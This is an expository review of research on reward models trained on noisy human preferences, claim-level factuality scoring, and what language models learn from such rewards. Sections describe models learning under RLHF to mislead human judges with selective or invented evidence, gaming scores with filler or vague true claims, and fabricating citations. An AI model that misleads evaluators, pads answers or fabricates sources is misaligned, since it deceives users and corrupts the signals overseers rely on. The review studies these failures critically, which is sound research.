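Which features are easiest to learn may also affect what a reward model learns from unreliable choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) studied this after an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. The workers failed to object 91% of the time.

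One participant preferred a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as their choice, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Participants may not have felt able to object to the switch. About a third of the explanations described the answer originally chosen, so some memory of it remained. The experiment shows that such preferences can be weakly held, but it doesn't show that real preference data contain switched choices.

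Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 preference pairs after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of them. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 with 10% of the labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. Length is easy to learn, so a model can probably still learn it when the labels are too noisy for it to learn subtler differences. The correlation could also have risen just because other qualities had less effect on the score.

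Accuracy on test pairs, the usual check, would barely reveal the damage. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between the better and worse answers halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

Close comparisons mattered most. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Two answers that differ only in what they say about Rayleigh's prize would be a close pair. Raters who miss an error should have a milder effect, because they choose at random and get about half the labels right, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Wu's models were also small, with at most 2 billion parameters, and nobody had labelled the factual errors in the data.

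### Whether more raters would help

If the clean answer wins 54.5% of the time, enough comparisons will reveal the difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number needed as about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from 50%. For 54.5%, that is about 1,300 comparisons. With 500 or fewer, which is typical for comparing chatbots, researchers would often find no difference and might wrongly conclude that raters don't care about the error.

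Preference datasets are much larger than that, and reward models can learn from very noisy ones. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels, and larger models still improved roughly as predicted, though the paper suggests that they need more data for the noise to average out. But no dataset contains 1,300 comparisons about Rayleigh's prize. The reward model has to learn a general penalty for false claims from thousands of different errors, which it can do only if it can recognise that they are all false. If it hasn't learned which prize Rayleigh won, it can't apply that penalty to a false claim about his prize.

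More data also can't restore the full penalty of 2.9. If each choice counts separately, a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 0.18. A majority vote on each pair does amplify the signal. With five independent raters per pair, the clean answer would win the majority vote on 58% of pairs, and with 101 raters it would win on 82%.

Majority voting amplifies mistakes in the same way. In the paracetamol example, the dangerous answer won 54.5% of individual comparisons, so a panel of 101 raters would choose it 82% of the time.

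These calculations also assume that raters miss errors independently. For AI judges this is far from true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 test items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that mixing model families or prompts didn't remove the shared errors. Adding more judges won't help if none of them has the correct information about the prize.

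Human raters can share blind spots too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under the same conditions may develop the same biases, and that checking whether raters agree can't remove those biases. A deadline that leaves no time to look anything up would be one such condition.

Developers could instead train the reward model to capture disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues built models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, using preference data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. The best model using the bottom of the range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness.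 The same approach might help with errors that a few raters reject strongly, but they didn't test it on factual errors.

Raters could also pool the errors they find instead of their votes. If each of five raters independently has a 10% chance of noticing the wrong prize, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If any rater reports it, the developer can check the claim and apply the full penalty, regardless of how the others voted.

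## Scoring answers claim by claim

When a long answer gets a single overall score, a false side-claim can go unnoticed if the rest of the answer is good. Claim-level scoring checks each claim separately and then combines the results, so clear writing can't make up for an error such as naming the wrong Nobel Prize. The checker still has to catch the error, and the rule for combining the results determines how much the error lowers the score.

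### From an answer to a score

Most systems follow the same steps, shown here with a sentence from the blue-sky answer:

1. Split the answer into claims. A language model turns "The effect takes its name from Lord Rayleigh, who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" into four: the effect takes its name from Lord Rayleigh, he won a Nobel Prize, he won it in 1904, and it was in Chemistry.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It was in Chemistry" becomes "Lord Rayleigh's 1904 Nobel Prize was in Chemistry".
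3. Find evidence, either in a chosen document or through a web search.
4. Give a verdict. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The simplest score is factual precision. If S of an answer's T claims are supported, precision is P = S/T, which is 3/4 = 0.75 for the Rayleigh sentence. If the model had split that sentence into only two claims, one about the name and one about the prize, it would score 0.50. How finely the model splits a sentence therefore affects how much an error lowers the score.

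### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore (2023) established this procedure for biographies. It checks claims against Wikipedia, usually the article about the person. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that says who directed the film *The Devil's Advocate*. The claim is true, but FActScore marks it as unsupported because the information is in the film's article, not Flaherty's. This flaw probably affects side-claims most, because an article covers the main facts about its subject and leaves related matters to other articles. For example, if an article on why the sky is blue doesn't mention Rayleigh's Nobel Prize, the true claim that he won it in Physics is marked as unsupported, just like the false claim that he won it in Chemistry.

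SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead, up to five times per claim. It also rewrites claims so that they make sense alone, and discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question. If it discards a false side-claim, that claim is never checked and doesn't lower the answer's score.

VeriScore, also from 2024, dropped that filter because its developers found that the filter removed many claims worth checking. It extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions, for instance, and uses the surrounding sentences as context. Researchers still use it. For example, *Only Say What You Know*, a 2026 paper on long-form factuality, runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

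Later systems mostly try to make checking faster, cheaper or more accurate. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, BAFE, starts with Wikipedia and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims, and BAFE agreed with their majority verdict 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for SAFE and 70.0% for FActScore. BAFE took about 7 minutes and cost about $0.07 per answer, while SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low and reuse what it finds. The model needs about three searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE.

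### One false claim in ten

Suppose the blue-sky answer contains one main claim and nine side-claims, and one of the ten is false. Precision is 0.90 whether the false claim is the main claim or a side-claim. A strict rule that fails any answer containing a falsehood gives 0 in both cases.

An importance-weighted rule gives each claim a weight w and divides the weight of the supported claims by the total weight:

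weighted precision = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if claim i is supported and 0 if it isn't. If the main claim has a weight of 5 and the others 1 each, the total is 14. The answer scores 13/14 = 0.93 if only one side-claim is false and 9/14 = 0.64 if only the main claim is false.

| Rule | False side-claim | False main claim | False side-claim, plus ten true fillers | False main claim, plus ten true fillers |
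|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted 5 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Importance weighting reduces the penalty for a false side-claim. Correcting the claim about Rayleigh's prize raises the score by 0.10 under plain precision but by only 0.07 with the weights. Most readers would probably agree that the main claim should count for more, but this weakens the incentive for accurate asides, which a developer may also want. The strict rule gives the strongest incentive, but only for correcting the last error, so fixing one of two false claims doesn't raise the score.

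The last two columns add ten filler claims, which are true but don't help to answer the question. They raise precision from 0.90 to 0.95 without correcting any errors, and when claims are weighted, they reduce the penalty for a false main claim by more than a third. A developer could give filler a weight of zero, but then false filler would not lower the score.

Filler is common. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that each model that answered at length included filler in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. When they used a filter to deny credit for irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests. These figures are upper limits, because people agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

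Precision does discourage guessing in an otherwise accurate answer. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. At a precision of 0.90, adding an aside that is 80% likely to be true lowers the score on average, while deleting the false claim about the prize raises it to 1. Scoring by precision alone therefore favours short answers that include only the safest facts.

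To avoid rewarding very short answers, SAFE and VeriScore also measure recall, or how much an answer covers. They set a target of K supported claims and combine recall with precision:

R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is typically the median for a group of models. The combined score makes guessing much more attractive. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. With K = 20, the ten-claim answer scores 18/30 = 0.60, so adding an aside that is only 31% likely to be true raises the expected score. Adding ten true filler claims would raise the score to 0.95. A later section covers what models learn when developers train them on such scores.

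### When the main claim is false

Wanner and colleagues tested how much claim-level scores react to an error in the most important part of an answer. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information falsified. In one answer, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. For questions with a single correct answer, the results were as follows, with GPT-4o checking the claims and deciding which were vital:

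| Measure | Original | Key information missing | Key information false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FActScore fell by only 6 points when the answer to the question was wrong. This is roughly the expected drop, since one false claim among 22 lowers the score by 4.5 points. The checker therefore seems to have caught most of the planted errors, but averaging over all the claims made their effect on the score small. An altered answer had about 4.6 vital claims, so one false claim among them should lower a score based only on vital claims by about 22 points, close to the observed drop of 24.

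A score that counts only vital claims can miss errors in side-claims. If GPT-4o labels the claim about Rayleigh's prize as less important, changing "Physics" to "Chemistry" doesn't affect the score. Wanner and colleagues falsified only key information, so they didn't measure how such an error affects the scores.

The vital-only score is also less useful for open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography. Answers to these questions have more vital claims, so falsifying one lowered the score only from 82.7% to 75.4%. Even on single-answer questions, the strictest measure (last row) flagged 45% of the unaltered answers. Some of those presumably contained real errors, while in others the checker may have missed the evidence.

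### Weights from popularity and relevance

A developer who wants every claim to count, but some more than others, has to give each claim a weight. Wanner and colleagues tried lowering the weight steadily from the most important claim to the least, but they doubt that each claim is more important than the next. They leave open how to choose the weights.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, weight each claim by how many other models make it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and a program merges the claims that mean the same thing. A claim that all three make gets a weight of 4, a claim that two make gets 3, and so on. They score answers with the weighted precision given above and also combine it with a weighted form of recall.

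Their example is a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One chatbot correctly names the Zhuang but says that their population exceeds 18 million, when the researchers' figure is over 19 million. Another chatbot names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one error in four claims, so plain precision is 0.75 for both. (Strictly speaking, a population over 19 million does exceed 18 million, so even the verdict on the minor error is debatable.)

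These weights favour the main claim by less than 5 to 1. If all three models make the main claim and only one makes each of the nine side-claims, the ten-claim answer scores 0.91 with a false side-claim and 0.82 with a false main claim. Popularity is also a rough guide to importance. If all three models mention Rayleigh's prize when they explain the blue sky, the prize gets the same weight as the scattering. False claims are harder to weight by popularity, because good models rarely make them. The worst error in the example could get a low weight unless the program matches "the Han" to the popular claim about the Zhuang.

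Two people rated answers to 50 of the questions, and their ratings correlated with the weighted score at 0.70. The reported p-value (0.036) fits a correlation across only nine points, one for each model tested. Ning and colleagues also didn't compare the ratings with an unweighted score, so the result is weak evidence that the weights helped.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply weights to recall. They collect the facts that a good answer should include from retrieved documents, and an AI judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (r) and salience (s), meaning how central it is to the topic. The weight and the score are:

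importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all the facts

With α and β both set to 1, a fact rated 5 on both scales has an importance of 2, one rated 2 on both has 0.5, and one rated 1 on both has 0. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full set. When all facts counted equally, GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% of them on one set of questions but 9.1% for biographies.

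Recall does little to discourage a false side-claim. If Rayleigh's Physics prize is on the list of facts, an answer that says "Chemistry" loses the same credit as one that never mentions a prize. Guessing can therefore raise the chatbot's recall a little but can't lower it, and only precision penalises a wrong guess.

### Who decides what is important

Language models assign all these weights, mostly by how important a claim is to the question or topic. By that standard, the false paracetamol dose in the earlier example is a minor error. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) weights claims in veterinary answers by how much harm they could do if they were false and a vet acted on them. A language model rates the potential harm from 1 to 5, and the formula raises that rating to the power of 2.426. A claim rated 5 therefore has about 50 times the weight of a claim rated 1, and about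 the same weight as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 combined.

Suppose the paracetamol answer has ten claims, with the dose rated 5 for harm and the other nine rated 2. A false dose would lower the score to 0.49. If the weights were based on relevance instead, with 5 for the main claim and 1 for the dose, the same error would lower it only to 0.93. VetScore checks claims only against the excerpts that the answer cites, so an answer that quoted a wrong dose from its source would still get full marks.

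Three vets or veterinary students rated each claim, and they agreed only moderately about harm, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more about whether an excerpt supported a claim, scoring 0.62. Annotators in the earlier study of fact-checkers nearly always agreed about importance, though that study measured agreement differently.

The weights also made little difference to the final score. Kartáč and colleagues compared automatic scores for whole answers with harm-weighted scores based on the experts' ratings. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.77 when the automatic score included harm and 0.79 when it didn't. Harm weights helped only when the researchers measured the total unsupported harm in a passage instead of its share. In that case, they raised the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74. A developer who wants to catch dangerous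 asides may therefore do better by flagging each unsupported high-harm claim than by averaging it with the rest.

### Mistakes in splitting and checking

Language models rarely misstate an answer when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that made no sense on their own. Kartáč and colleagues found mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 passages.

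The splits are much less consistent from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims. Zheng and colleagues found that older systems tend to extract too many small or redundant claims. If a system lists "Rayleigh won a Nobel Prize" three times in slightly different words, the false claim about Chemistry becomes a smaller share of the total.

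Splitting too little causes a different error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker sometimes approved a claim with several parts because the evidence supported some of them. For example, a page confirming that Rayleigh won a Nobel Prize in 1904 could lead a checker to approve the false claim that he "won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Chemistry". According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each part has its own evidence and reliable verdicts, but otherwise can make no difference or do harm. *ElementCheck* (2026) instead keeps each sentence whole and checks the factual elements inside it.

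Wrong verdicts are a bigger problem for side-claims than errors in splitting an answer into claims. Zheng and colleagues measured how often several systems approved claims that people had labelled unsupported. Four of the systems ran on GPT-4.1 or a model trained for the task, and EAVer ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| System | Unsupported claims approved | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
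| FActScore | 47% | 36 |
| SAFE | 66% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 19 |
| VeriFastScore (a faster successor to VeriScore) | 36% | 16 |
| EAVer | 36% | 3 |

If a checker approves half of all false claims, the expected penalty for a false side-claim in a ten-claim answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

EAVer's verdicts were right 85% of the time when its confidence was high, 67% when it was moderate and 80% when it was low. Zheng and colleagues think that claims in the middle group look familiar and lead to searches that are too broad. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so the relevant pages mention both years. A search for Rayleigh's prize could cause the same confusion, because his collaborator Ramsay won the Chemistry prize in the same year.

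Amatya and colleagues found the opposite bias in VeriScore, which was too harsh on their set of answers rather than too lenient. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had approved but only 65% of those it had rejected. The two studies used different answers and different underlying models. Amatya's answers came from versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose false claims may have been easier to recognise.

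Ning and colleagues tried to improve the verdicts by having three AI agents, with roles such as critic or news author, debate each claim before a vote. With GPT-4o mini, the system caught between 59% and 84% of the false claims in five test sets, compared with 44% to 79% for SAFE. It also rejected many true claims, which made up 45% of its rejections on one test set.

The choice of evidence can change a score more than any of this. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 35% on biographies in their study and 8% in Jafari's, although both studies chose their biography subjects from the FActScore test. It is therefore hard to interpret a precision score without knowing where the evidence came from, and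 a low score doesn't mean most of the claims are false.

### People checking one sentence at a time

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how AI could help people check facts. They had careful raters label 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users as accurate or inaccurate. They used sentences rather than whole answers because reliable labels were easier to collect for sentences. Online workers then judged the same sentences with full internet access.

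Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several workers 80.6%, and an AI checker that searched the web 87.7%. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

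This also makes checking much less work, because people need to read only about 15% of the sentences. But the method misses any error that the checker marks as correct with high confidence. For example, if the checker gives high confidence to the false claim that Rayleigh's prize was in Chemistry, no person will see that sentence.

The researchers then gave workers different kinds of AI help with the uncertain sentences. When workers saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did well if the AI was right, with an accuracy of up to 86%. But if the AI was wrong, they did worse than workers with no help, which is a sign of over-reliance. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages avoided this:

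| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

With this kind of help and majority voting, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But by a later round, individual workers from the same pool had improved to 82.7% accuracy without help, and search results and quotations no longer made a clear difference. Showing workers the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

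Judging sentences separately should help catch false side-claims, because a good explanation elsewhere in the answer can't make up for them. But a sentence can contain both a main claim and an aside, and people may overlook the aside, as Baker and Wagner's students did. Jain and colleagues didn't report accuracy separately for main and peripheral claims.

### Accuracy and answer length

Longer answers contain more claims to check, and the extra claims are less accurate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for descriptions of 100 to 500 words and studied their accuracy with BAFE. For descriptions of 183 people, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

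The number of unsupported claims rises quickly despite these seemingly small drops. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one. About 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words would be unsupported, almost twice the rate in the 100-word version.

One of the three explanations Zhao and colleagues tested is that early errors lead to later ones, but when they put a false fact in the first sentence, the precision of the remaining sentences hardly changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% without it). Another is that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer, but when they varied the length of an opening section from about 100 to 400 words or more, precision in the next section stayed at about 92.5%.

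The best-fitting explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. GPT-4o was more accurate when it wrote 200 words each on two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on one part. For early life and personal life, precision was 85.4% with the shorter sections and 82.5% with the longer ones. An aside that changes the subject may therefore be less likely to be false than another detail on the same subject, although this experiment compared sections of biographies and tested only one model.

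## What models learn from whole-answer and claim-level rewards

When a model runs out of facts it can state reliably, it may stop writing, admit that it isn't sure, guess, or pad the answer with safe facts about something else, depending partly on its training. Several teams have tested this by training models on whole-answer or claim-level rewards and counting the errors before and after, which is more direct than inferring the incentives from a scoring rule.

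### Rewards learned from preferences

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training with a reward model. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. One version used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), and another used one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments.

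Thirty-five people then judged the arguments. They had access to the story, spent up to three minutes on each question, and earned $3 for a correct verdict or $1.50 for a wrong one. People agreed with the model 9.4 percentage points more often after it was trained on the Arena-based reward, although it was barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the other reward model, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

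These errors are all in the main answer. Wen and colleagues counted wrong answers but not invented quotations from a story, which are technically side-claims because deleting them wouldn't change which answer the model chose.

The 2026 ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that bugs probably explain much of the effect. The training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left too little text to settle 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention this.

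The critics repeated the experiment with the Arena-based reward, using Llama 3.1 and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the model learned little beyond guessing, but the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. They did not repeat the other experiments or the study with human raters. So people did accept more wrong answers from Wen's models, but that finding is weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

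For side-claims, though, the bug resembles normal practice. A reward model that scores the Rayleigh answer without any learned or retrieved information about the prize can't check that claim, just as a reward model that wasn't given the story can't check claims about the story.

Preference training can also make models less accurate without any such bug. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested direct preference optimisation (DPO) on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It increased the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of the models and reduced it in the other two. For Qwen2-7B, the share rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

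They then had GPT-4o-mini label every answer in the training data as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two. They also changed the quantity that training minimises for each pair to:

−log σ(β(m − λΔh))

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model, and β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. The margin m measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, so a positive λ makes training push harder on those pairs. This brought the error rate below the original model's in six of the seven cases. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell most, from 42.4% to 8.4%, though the model became slightly less helpful.

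The effect on side-claims is unclear because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and judged the results, and it counted an answer as hallucinated only if it scored below 5 out of 10. The Rayleigh answer would probably score above that cutoff. The labels could also lead to small errors being penalised too heavily. If GPT-4o-mini flagged the answer's false claim about the prize, the method would rank a vague but error-free reply about "the atmosphere and stuff" above a good explanation with one slip. If both answers contained an error, the method would keep the original preference.

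An AI judge's overall rating can have the same effect as ordinary preference data. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on an AI judge's 0-to-10 rating of each answer's quality. The share of unsupported claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers for general quality, stayed about the same. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, though this is weak evidence on its own.

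### Made-up citations

A citation makes an answer look well supported whether or not the cited work exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) tested whether training teaches models to exploit this. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. A third were about well-known works, a third about obscure ones, and a third about works that don't exist.

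The answers came from twelve models, four successive versions each of three open models (Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion and OLMo 2 with 13 billion). The first version of each had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The third had been through preference training, and the fourth was the finished model. Software looked up each citation in several databases, and an AI judge with web search reviewed those the software couldn't confirm.

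For obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a made-up citation rose from 4.8% in the first versions to 56.7% in the last. Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Compared with the first versions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, with no further rise in the finished models. Part of the increase may simply come from learning to answer in the expected form, because the first versions rarely cited anything. Only 5.3% of the earliest OLMo 2 model's answers contained a citation, against 76% for the finished one.

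Fabrication did not rise most for obscure works, either in these twelve models or after Naboulsi added three more. Naboulsi had predicted that it would, because real citations for such works are hard to recall.

Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of models past the first stage from 34% to 74%. Asking for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, the share of answers that cited anything fell from 68% to 32% across all the models.

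Naboulsi also built a crude judge that used only surface features of the citations. It rated the finished OLMo 2 model's answer above the earliest version's 86% of the time, mostly because the finished model gave more citations. Search Arena's voters likewise favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. A reward with that weakness could teach models to fabricate citations, but Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, so the study can't show that this happened. Many of the study's questions asked for particular works, so a made-up citation was often the main claim rather than a side-claim.

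### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a claim-level reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at Meta. A faster version of VeriScore, the claim checker described earlier, counted an answer's supported claims (S) and total claims (T). The reward was:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μW

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

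The team added the third term because a model can score well on the first two while ignoring the question. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing each trained model's answers with the original model's.

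| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

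In the main result, the reward for precision and relevance lowered the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and raised the number of supported claims by 23%. GPT-4o slightly preferred the new answers.

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone can produce less detailed or less relevant answers. In this comparison, the answers became less relevant but contained more supported claims. The formula probably contributed, because adding 1 to the denominator slightly favours longer answers. At 70% precision, an answer with 7 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.64, and one with 28 out of 40 scores 0.68. Adding the explicit reward for detail raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the answers even less often. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model was including true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

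DPO on pairs chosen for precision got almost the same precision as the main run, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. A developer who measured only precision would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

This reward penalises false side-claims heavily if the checker spots them. Suppose the plain blue-sky answer contains nine true claims, which score 9/10 = 0.90. Adding the right prize raises the score to 10/11 = 0.91, and adding the wrong one lowers it to 9/11 = 0.82. Beating the reference answer adds only 0.1, so the false claim would have to raise the chance of winning by about 82 percentage points to offset this loss. If the checker approved half of such errors, the required rise would be 36 points, which is still a lot to expect from a remark about a prize.

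### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues, whose run with an AI judge made Qwen3-8B less accurate, also tried a stricter reward. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with passages from web pages. The answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so an error about a prize lowers the reward as much as an error in explaining scattering.

They trained two Qwen3 models on requests from real ChatGPT conversations and compared this binary reward with the judge's rating and VeriScore. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini extracted and checked the claims in the trained models' long answers, which were biographies and descriptions of other subjects.

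| Reward | Unsupported claims, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Unsupported claims, 4B | AlpacaEval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| AI judge's rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 68.1% | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 53.9 | 37.7% | 43.0 |

For Qwen3-4B, the binary reward cut the rate of unsupported claims by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for the VeriScore reward. For the larger model, the cuts were closer, at 39% and 34%, but the VeriScore-trained version lost much more on AlpacaEval. Its answers had shifted towards irrelevant facts and broad statements that were hard to get wrong.

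The model trained on the binary reward mostly left out claims it would have got wrong. In a comparison reported with the Qwen3-8B results, the average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5.

Filler doesn't help under the binary reward, because an extra true claim can't raise a score above 1 and an extra false one can reduce it to 0. In the earlier example of a chatbot that got 40% of its asides wrong, training raised the share of answers with a false aside from 20% to 35%. Under the binary reward, a plain answer scores 1 and an answer with an aside scores 0.6 on average, so training of the same strength (β = 3 in the earlier formula) lowers that share from 20% to about 9%. If the checker missed half the false asides, the share would still fall to 14%.

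The obvious way to exploit such a reward is to say very little. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set too weak a penalty for drifting from the original model, the answers became short and uninformative, and the AlpacaEval score dropped. A stronger penalty prevented this. They also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, so the good scores on those tests are partly due to the stopping rule.

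They also tried softer versions of the reward. When the reward was the percentage of claims that nothing contradicted, the model learned to write true but less relevant statements. When the checker rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, the model learned which writing styles the checker scored higher.

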